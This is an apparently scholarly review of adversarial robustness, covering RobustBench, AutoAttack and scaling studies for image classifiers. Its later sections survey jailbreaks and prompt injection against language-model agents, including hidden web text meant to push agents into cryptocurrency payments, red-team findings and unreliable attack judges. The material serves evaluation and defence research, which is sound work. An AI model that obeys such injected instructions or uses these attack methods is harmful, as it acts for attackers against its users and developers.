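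In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet networks. They searched an image generator for pictures that one network confidently called, say, a lion and another a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network's label matched a participant's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched it about 85% to 87% of the time.

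The four networks' average was bound to be about 50%, because every answer had to agree with exactly one of two networks. A truly human-like network would have done much better than its rivals, but none did. The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these networks too, the more robust ones were not measurably closer to people.

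Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks ranging from not robust at all to among the best available. They started from noise and followed each network's gradient until it assigned 90% confidence to a class, then measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. This number tended to fall as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. For natural photographs of one class, it was about 10. Only a few classes in the most robust networks, such as dogs and horses, produced pictures that people could recognize.

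The comparison with photographs probably overstates the gap, because people also recognize dogs in drawings and noisy pictures. But the unrecognizable pictures are direct evidence that even very robust networks confidently classify inputs that people can't make sense of. A trend across networks with a wide range of robustness can disappear among robust networks alone, which may be why this result differs from those of Feather and Reznik.

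The evidence from brain recordings is similarly mixed. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with two visual areas in macaque monkeys. The networks closely resembled one another but differed from the monkeys' brains. However, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that perturbations designed on robust models of the brain had a larger effect on other models than noise of equal size. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes fitting a robust network to recordings from a high-level visual area, then using it to design image changes meant to steer the activity of neurons there.

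Robust networks are therefore useful for finding picture changes that matter to people, but they don't sort pictures into categories as people do. Adversarial training directly shapes only how a network treats pictures close to its training examples. Reznik and colleagues suggest using classifiers that also model what each class looks like. Such classifiers predicted people's judgements better than ordinary ones in earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody has run the comparison on ImageNet-sized pictures like those in the 2026 experiment.

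## Robust-accuracy leaderboards and what they rewarded

Robust accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a network resembles human vision, and Gilmer and colleagues argued that it is also a poor guide to protection against realistic attackers. Researchers have still ranked defences by it since 2017 because it sums up each defence in one number that others can check.

### Early contests and lists

Mądry and colleagues released their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, kept them fixed, and publicly ranked attacks by how low each drove the networks' accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 network, the top two attacks eventually differed by only 0.03 percentage points, or three pictures in a test set of 10,000. Croce and colleagues warned that some attacks might have become too specialized because so many researchers had tested theirs on the same few networks.

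Google Brain took a different approach with a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues justify it on security grounds in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), arguing that researchers who test their own defence can prepare only for attacks they have thought of, while independent teams that want to win will try others. Some teams submitted programs that altered pictures and others submitted classifiers. The organizers ran every attack against every classifier on 5,000 secret pictures. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning attacks, the budget ranged from 4 to 16 brightness steps. Attackers could not query the classifiers, so they had to rely on transfer. In the contest where any wrong label counted as a success, the winner designed its perturbations on eight networks at once.

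*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the defence that came first among 107 teams, which used a network to try to remove the perturbation before classification. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that this defence scored 95.3%, but that its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The score was an average over all attacks, whereas a real attacker would choose the most effective one. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. The average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds.

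The contest also ended on a fixed date, so it could rank only the defences that existed then. RobustML, a community website, had no deadline. It collected researchers' claims about their defences and other people's attempts to refute them. But nobody ran a standard attack on each new entry, and Croce and colleagues found that volunteers submitted evaluations too rarely to keep the list current.

### AutoAttack

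Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a standard test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on only the pictures that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. A version of PGD adjusts its own step size while maximizing the usual training loss. It begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point it has found.
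2. The same search runs with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the network, and keeps those that help.

The second attack still works when very large scores make the usual gradient round to zero, as in defensive distillation. Its loss divides by a difference between scores, so that their scale cancels out. In its basic form, for a picture with true class *y*, it is

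$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where *z* holds the scores and π₁ and π₃ mark the highest and third-highest. If the scores are 5 for frog (the true class), 2 for cat and 1 for dog, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −3/4, so the attack still has a direction to follow.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. They called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack, but it has become the usual final test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of robustness.

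### The rules of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack in 2020. The perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ table and 0.5 in the ℓ2 table, and the ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. The attacker knows everything about the model. Anyone may submit a defence if a public paper describes it, and the organizers run AutoAttack themselves on the submitted weights.

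The leaderboards exclude models whose gradients are zero, randomized models, and models that solve an optimization problem for every input, because these designs often mask gradients without removing the errors. A randomized model can also give different answers on different runs, which makes the definition of robust accuracy less clear.

The project's documentation makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

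Some defences meet all the rules, yet AutoAttack still overestimates their robustness. RobustBench raises a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished, since an attack without gradients should add little. The warning came out of a test of *k*-winners-take-all, the defence that relied on abrupt jumps in the network's output. Its inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts, rather than one, reduced it to 7.4%. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and ranks defences by the lowest accuracy found in any test.

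### Why the score is an upper bound

Suppose a network misclassifies one picture in a test set of ten without any attack. AutoAttack then starts with the other nine. The first attack fools the network on three, the second on one more, and the last two on none. The network still classifies five of the ten pictures correctly, so its robust accuracy is 50%.

Each successful attack produces an image that anyone can feed to the network to confirm the mistake, so those four errors are certain. For the five images that survived, we know only that the four attacks failed to find an adversarial copy. If one of the five has a copy that all four attacks missed, the network's true robust accuracy is 40%. The measured 50% is therefore an upper bound, which further tests may lower.

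A mathematical proof can give a lower bound. If someone proves that no permitted change can fool the network on three of the ten pictures, its true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Most entries have no useful lower bound.

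### The record since 2018

The table shows the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard at the end of each year, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The record did not rise in 2022.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Training data and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | Original training pictures |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | Extra photographs |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | Extra photographs, larger network |
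| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | Extra photographs, new ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 50 million synthetic pictures, modified architecture |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 300 million synthetic pictures, larger network |

The first row is Mądry and colleagues' network. They had reported 45.8% robust accuracy under their own PGD attack, and AutoAttack lowered that figure by less than two points.

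In April 2026 the top entry was still the 2024 network, at 73.71%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (AAAI 2025), reported 74.97% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench did not list their network. Scores were much lower on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench's best figure was 42.66% and Wu and colleagues reported 44.07%.

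### Where the gains came from

RobustBench records each entry's architecture and training data, so one can compare entries that differ mainly in one respect.

New training methods account for much of the early progress. Among networks that had the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues' entry and were trained without extra images of any kind, the best score rose from 44.0% in 2018 to 53.1% in 2019, 56.2% in 2020 and 58.0% in 2022. About 12 of the 14 points gained came in the first two years.

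Additional pictures raised robust accuracy about as much as several years of new methods. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained a large network that scored 65.9% with extra photographs and 57.1% without them. The following year they replaced the extra photographs with 100 million synthetic pictures, and a network of the same design scored 66.1%. Better image generators then raised scores again. A medium-sized network scored 63.4% with 100 million synthetic pictures in 2021 and 67.3% with 20 million better ones in 2023, though other details of the training also changed.

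Larger networks scored higher, with diminishing returns. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks of four sizes with one million synthetic pictures. From smallest to largest, the networks scored 56.7%, 60.7%, 64.2% and 64.6%. Changes to the architecture have mattered less. The modified design that set the record in 2023 scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than the standard one.

Wu and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Their smaller transformer scored 71.3%, compared with 70.7% for a convolutional network three times its size trained for the same number of passes through the data. Using a larger transformer and training it five times as long added another 3.7 points. In a separate test with a PGD attack, the smaller transformer had 56.9% robust accuracy when trained only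 on original pictures and 73.8% when nine in ten training pictures were synthetic. The synthetic pictures made far more difference than the architecture, which the paper's title credits.

### Scaling laws for robustness

The authors of the 2024 record wanted to know how far more computing power could take this approach. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

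$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. In the full version, *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.

The formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. So Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more compute, they then set the record of 73.7%.

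The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. Their record network needed a little over 10²¹. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that nobody finds a more efficient method. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that larger versions of the same approach will solve the problem.

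### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each altered picture and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy. If they had also recognized every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

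The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid because the attack had left no recognizable trace of the original object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had turned a horse, say, into a passable picture of something else without changing any pixel value by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

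The budget is supposed to keep the true label unchanged, so a network that judged these pictures as people do would have its correct answers scored as errors. The problem gets worse as networks become more robust, because an attack on an ordinary network can succeed with meaningless changes, while an attack on a robust one often has to change what the picture shows, as Gaziv and colleagues had found with larger photographs.

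Invalid pictures do not explain the gap between networks and people. Removing them raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, which left the gap at about 17 points.

The human estimate is rough because it comes from a very small sample of three people, all of whom worked on the project. Their accuracy on the unaltered pictures was roughly 89%, about 25 points higher than on the attacked ones, so nearly a third of their errors might have occurred without the attack. AutoAttack also altered the pictures to fool the network, and changes designed to fool people might have lowered human accuracy further. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau could therefore be partly a coincidence.

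Bartoldson and colleagues recommended removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that don't change an image's correct label. RobustBench's main table still uses the original test and perturbation budget. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

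### Attacks that are easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with several methods and trained a simple detector for each. The detector used a Fourier transform to measure how much detail a picture had at each scale, and a standard classifier then labelled the picture as altered or not. AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture, but the best detector that saw only the pictures caught all of the altered ones. Against two older attacks that look for the smallest change that will fool the network, the same kind of detector missed 43% and 53% of the altered pictures, little better than guessing.

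An attack that always triggers an alarm is not much of a threat to a real system. But the experiment breaks the field's own testing rules, because the attacker did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The network was also undefended, so a much smaller change would have fooled it, as the two older attacks showed. False alarms would also have made the detector a nuisance in practice. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, the published scores imply false alarms on about 8% of the unaltered ones.

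The objection is even weaker for research on generalization. RobustBench estimates whether errors exist within the budget, and they exist whether or not a second program can spot them. Lorenz and colleagues' warning against generalizing from tiny pictures is better supported. In their tests on ImageNet, the best picture-only detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's pictures at 32 by 32 pixels and about 4% at 64 by 64.

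### Defences that fit the test

A fixed set of attacks invites people to build defences that happen to resist those attacks and no others. RobustBench's tables contain several apparent examples, each of which adds a component to a network that was already robust:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, under the strongest known test |
|---|---|---|---|
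| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every row shows an improvement under AutoAttack and a loss under the adapted test. Neither adapted test needed a new idea. Testers defeated MeanSparse by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the added component, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018. For the Neural ODE block, they also tested it on adversarial images made for the original network. RobustBench's automatic warning flagged the Neural ODE block as doubtful but did not flag MeanSparse.

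The second column of scores corrects the first only if readers use it. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) surveys all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tables. It ranks them by the AutoAttack column and so lists a MeanSparse network as the most robust for CIFAR-10. Outside tests are also optional. For seven of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries, the strongest known attack result is the AutoAttack score itself, and the table doesn't show whether stronger attacks failed or nobody has tried them. Most of these seven are plain adversarially trained networks, a type that has held up well in the past.

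Some researchers have tried to make the test less predictable. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that searches for effective combinations of attacks. But the program builds them from AutoAttack's components, so it would not have found the approximation that defeated MeanSparse.

### One budget and no random defences

Testing a model against a single perturbation budget doesn't measure its robustness to other changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table and found an average gap of 23.5 points when it considered the worst case across several norms. RobustBench has separate tables for ℓ2 changes and for corruptions such as fog, but a model can lead one table without appearing in the others. RobustBench's tutorial shows three of its robust models doing much worse than an ordinary network on foggy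 images, as Ford and colleagues had found for adversarial training.

RobustBench's rules exclude many defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model, because these typically add random noise. Croce and colleagues admit that the rules could bias the table against good ideas, and they promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, which has no such rules, lists a randomized network at 82.6% under AutoAttack, nine points above RobustBench's leader. If that figure were sound, it would be the largest advance in years, but adaptive attacks have repeatedly overturned results like this on randomized networks. Excluding the network is reasonable for a ranking that has to be reliable, but it leaves people who build such defences with no trusted way to show that one works.

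Croce and colleagues call ℓp robustness necessary but not sufficient, and write that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment. The uses they list for ℓp-robust models include transfer to new tasks, interpretability, better generalization and more stable training of image generators. The project also lets anyone download most of the ranked networks, which makes it easy to study many at once. Croce's group did this and found that most networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their predicted probabilities implied.

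### What counted as progress

The leaderboard made inflated claims much harder to publish. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 table, with clean accuracy of 89% to 94% and robust accuracy of 0% to 1.4%. Before AutoAttack, an expert could need days to show that such a defence had failed, but now the defence's inventors can find out before they submit the paper.

A common scale also made small improvements publishable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a form of adversarial training that uses little compute. That beats the two strongest earlier methods of its kind by 0.46 and 0.35 points, or 46 and 35 test images out of 10,000. The paper's more useful result, which is harder to rank, is that none of four training runs collapsed with its new safeguard, while half collapsed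 without it.

Someone choosing a model for a working system needs several things that the ranking leaves out. One is clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, which RobustBench displays but doesn't rank by. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ table averaged 7.6 points lower on this measure than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The sixth-placed entry, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the leader. By Goodfellow's break-even calculation, the sixth-placed model makes fewer errors than the leader unless more than about 27% of inputs are attacks.

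The ranking also doesn't reward defences that make attacks slow, expensive or easy to trace. Google used a secret scrambling key to protect Gmail's file-type model with almost no overhead. The same defence would not raise a model's ranking on RobustBench, which assumes the attacker knows everything about the model, including any key.

Scientists can use the scores as measurements. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models' AutoAttack results with measures of how closely the models match human and animal vision, and found only a weak overall correlation. But the scores do not measure how much an experiment explains. In one of the field's most informative experiments, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on "robustified" pictures. The network had 21.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which would have placed it second to last in RobustBench's table for that budget, above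 only the network with no defence. The weakest adversarially trained network in the table scores 66.09%.

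## Language models: real attackers and harder measurement

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because its users agree on a perturbation budget and on what counts as an error. Chatbot researchers agree on neither, but chatbots do face attackers with obvious motives.

A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the model's own user, that is meant to make a language model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker puts in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the user, who is then the victim. The damage can be worse if the model is an agent, meaning that it can send messages, run programs or make payments.

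In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini connects this with the older work. A chatbot can look well behaved in ordinary conversation, much as a classifier can look accurate on ordinary pictures, but the chatbot's developers also want it to behave well on the worst input.

### Attackers without a budget

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why a budget made sense for pictures. (The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.) A classifier's correct answer depends on the picture. If someone replaces a cat with a dog and the label changes to "dog", nothing has gone wrong, so the attacker has to stay close to the original, and ε is a rough way of enforcing that. But a chatbot's developer wants it never to give instructions for building explosives,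 whatever the prompt. Nothing in the prompt has to stay the same, so the attacker looks for the worst prompt of any kind instead of the worst small change:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} H\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of all possible prompts and *H* measures how harmful the model's answer is. This problem has no original input and no ε. It also has no true label, so someone has to define *H*.

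A jailbreaker resembles the thief with the stolen phone among Gilmer and colleagues' five kinds of attacker, because both may submit anything. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page is closer to the spammer, because the page has to carry a particular payload. If the user also looks at the page, it must not arouse suspicion. Invisible text meets that condition whatever its length or message, so a limit on pixel changes would be irrelevant. ε was designed only for attackers who must stay close to an input that someone else chose, and neither of these attackers has to.

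Dropping every limit creates a new difficulty, because a user can type in a harmful passage and ask the chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot then produces harmful text, but the user learns nothing from it. Rando and colleagues see no agreed standard for excluding such trivial cases.

Searching for the worst input is also harder. PGD changes every pixel slightly, but a word can only be replaced with a different word. With a vocabulary of 128,000 word fragments, there are about 10¹⁰² different prompts of 20 fragments, and an attacker can use the gradient only to choose which substitutions to try. Rando and colleagues write that people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do, so a defender can't rely on an automatic test. Their evidence is from 2024, and AI agents have since invented better attack algorithms.

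Some attackers can change the model as well as the prompt. Studying this in a classifier would be pointless, because anyone allowed to retrain it could ruin its accuracy. But someone who downloads a language model may want a single piece of dangerous information and not care whether the model still works afterwards.

### Attacks on working products

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They also note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate far more widely on online forums than the gibberish that optimization produces. In one operation, the team used only handwritten prompts to combine several weaknesses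 in a product and extract private user data.

The red team's attacks show that such attacks are possible, not that criminals use them. The same is true of the attacks in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, a version of Anthropic's model that works inside a web browser.

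There is also evidence that criminals are interested in indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

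Both sources are trade-press articles, and planted hidden text is evidence only of an attempted attack. Deciding how much to spend on protection also requires knowing how many agents obeyed the text and how much money their users lost. But the websites do show attackers with a clear motive for fooling the model, which Gilmer and colleagues could not find for most image defences in 2018. The security reason for studying these attacks is therefore much stronger for agents than it was for image classifiers.

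The evidence is stronger for some attacks than for others. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, found that 84% of mentions in the literature concern bypassing a model's safety training. Attacks that make a model slow or very expensive to run get little attention, and no public benchmark covers them, although published ones have multiplied the text a model processes by 46.

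### Six problems that became harder to define

Rando and colleagues support their argument with six case studies. Most of them compare a problem that researchers had studied in small classifiers with its counterpart in language models:

| Problem | In classifiers | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A small change causes a wrong label | Any prompt may be used, and "harmful" has no formal definition |
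| Models that resist retraining | Not worth studying | The attacker can change both the prompt and the weights |
| Poisoned training data | A planted trigger produces one chosen label | The planted behaviour is vague, and later training may overwrite it |
| Prompt injection | No close counterpart | The goal is often clear, but the possible inputs are unlimited |
| Finding out whether an item was in the training data | The items are separate and known | Copies and near-copies blur the question |
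| Unlearning | Remove the influence of one item | Remove a whole topic but keep related knowledge |

Unlearning is the clearest example of this change. A classifier has unlearned an item if it behaves as if it had never seen it, and exact methods exist for achieving this. With a language model, the aim may be to remove knowledge of bioweapons without damaging knowledge of biology, and nobody can say exactly which biological knowledge counts as knowledge of bioweapons.

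The argument is weakest for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues say that success is hard to define there, but they also point out that a tester can check directly whether an agent sent an unauthorized email, which is as clear an outcome as a wrong label. Prompt injection is hard to study because there are many possible attacks and testing them requires a realistic environment.

Rando and colleagues also answer the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier must use the label "guacamole" for guacamole and never for cats. They reply that people can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, so it is hard even to define what the model must never produce. Another objection is that companies can protect users with several layers of defences, some of them secret. They accept that this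 helps, but warn that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the system properly.

A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The paper's reply is that this may be true on average, but the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful text under some attack. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. If tests are too unreliable to show progress, they also can't show that there has been none.

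### Deciding whether an attack worked

Testing an image classifier is easy to automate because a program only has to compare two labels. Testing a chatbot requires reading its answers, which researchers usually leave to another language model, called a judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers attacked four models with 100 harmful requests in five ways, and used one judge to select the answers it labeled harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these answers and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (This figure follows the paper's counts, because the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than guessing.

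People rated only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognize. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges are useless on ordinary answers. Because people didn't rate the unflagged answers, the study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

But false alarms matter a great deal when an attack makes many attempts. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags even one answer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

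The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged answer to 71% with five. Adding more judges helps less because they tend to make the same mistakes, and on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

Human ratings don't establish how dangerous an answer is, either. The raters assessed whether the answer was an attempt to comply, so they could label it harmful even if its instructions would never work. That is reasonable for testing whether safety training holds, but it is weak evidence of whether an attacker gained anything.

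*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also finds that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It replaces the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks, which reduces false alarms but misses some real jailbreaks.

### A standard test for jailbreaks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, to create a common test. The team gave eight publicly downloadable models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The score is the "resilience gap", the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack. This resembles the difference between an image classifier's clean and robust accuracy.

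On average, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The average increase for the three smaller models was about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the average change for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

Maple and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the larger models are secure. A model may fail to understand a rewritten request, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The judges also tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

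This test is also weak by the rules for testing image defences, because it uses a fixed set of known attacks without adapting them to each model. Real attackers can keep trying new ones. The test also covers only single text prompts, so it can't show how an agent with access to email would respond to an injected instruction.

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. Approved auditors may examine the prompts, but other researchers can't repeat the test. RobustBench could publish everything because misclassified images, such as a frog labeled as a truck, aren't useful to criminals.

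### Simpler objectives or realistic tests

Rando and colleagues name two valid reasons for research on attacks: finding real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason and reviewers to judge it accordingly. The 2019 testing guidelines by Carlini and colleagues listed three reasons but applied the same rules to all of them. A security paper can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, as long as the potential damage is clear. A scientific paper should study a narrow, formal problem. For example, it could let the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, which would restore a limit similar to ε.

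Leo Schwinn of the Technical University of Munich and six others took a similar position in 2025, calling for simpler objectives that are easier to reproduce and measure. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), to which Schwinn also contributed, describes how small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. With a simple objective, such as making a model output one exact sentence, a program could check the result without a judge.

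Bullwinkel and colleagues give reasons to prefer realistic tests. A benchmark can measure only the kinds of harm already identified, but new abilities create new kinds. When models became more persuasive, Microsoft's team connected one to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam. The same model can be harmless as a writing assistant but risky when it summarizes patient records, so testing the model alone can miss the danger.

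In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues found that AI agents were much worse at breaking real defences than at breaking those written as exercises. They therefore concluded that security tests should match real applications as closely as possible.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company deciding whether to release an agent and a scientist comparing two training methods need different tests. They disagree mainly about what failure on simple problems implies. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't solve narrow, formal problems have little hope of solving broader ones. This is true of a model that must withstand every possible input, but a company can limit what an agent is allowed to do. If an agent needs its user's approval for every payment, a hidden instruction to pay someone does less damage even when the model follows it.

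### Unreadable text that carries meaning

The scientific questions have carried over to language models too, though with far fewer experiments. The closest counterpart to Ilyas and colleagues' work is by Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They took an ordinary sentence *S* and searched for a string *x* that looks like gibberish to people but from which language models can recover the sentence:

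$$\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

The sums run over two models *M* and a set of instructions *t*, such as a request to translate the string into plain English. Five other models then answered normal questions about the gibberish. When the text described invented facts, the models got 98% right with the original sentences, 80% with the gibberish, and 54% with a control that shuffled the words and mixed them with symbols. For simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%, respectively.

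The gibberish therefore carries more meaning than shuffled words do, and different models can use that meaning. But it often contains recognizable pieces of the original words, and the search selected it for carrying meaning. This makes the result less surprising than Ilyas and colleagues' finding that a network could learn from perturbations selected only to fool another network.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions turned into gibberish. In a standard comparison of chatbot answers, these models did about as well as ones trained on readable instructions. But a small model may have learned mainly from the answers, since it scored 57.9% on one set of common-sense questions after training on gibberish and 60.4% after training with no instructions. A larger model scored 69.3% with gibberish and 55.9% with no instructions,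 which suggests that it did use the gibberish.

The same jailbreak often works on several models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that this transfer is more likely when two models represent text internally in similar ways. Training one model on another's harmless answers also increased transfer. These results are evidence against the idea that each jailbreak exploits a quirk of one model, but they don't show whether models resemble one another because they learned the same useful patterns or because they share a flaw. The paper also reports that weak judges greatly overestimate transfer.

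*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the features that gibberish attack strings activate inside the models. Pairs of attack strings had an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.09 between attack strings and random text. If each string activates ten features, two attack strings share about five, while an attack string and random text share fewer than two. The overlap between attack strings might come from whatever makes the attacks work, or only from the odd style of text that the search for such strings produces. Comparing them with similar gibberish that fails as an attack would help distinguish these explanations.

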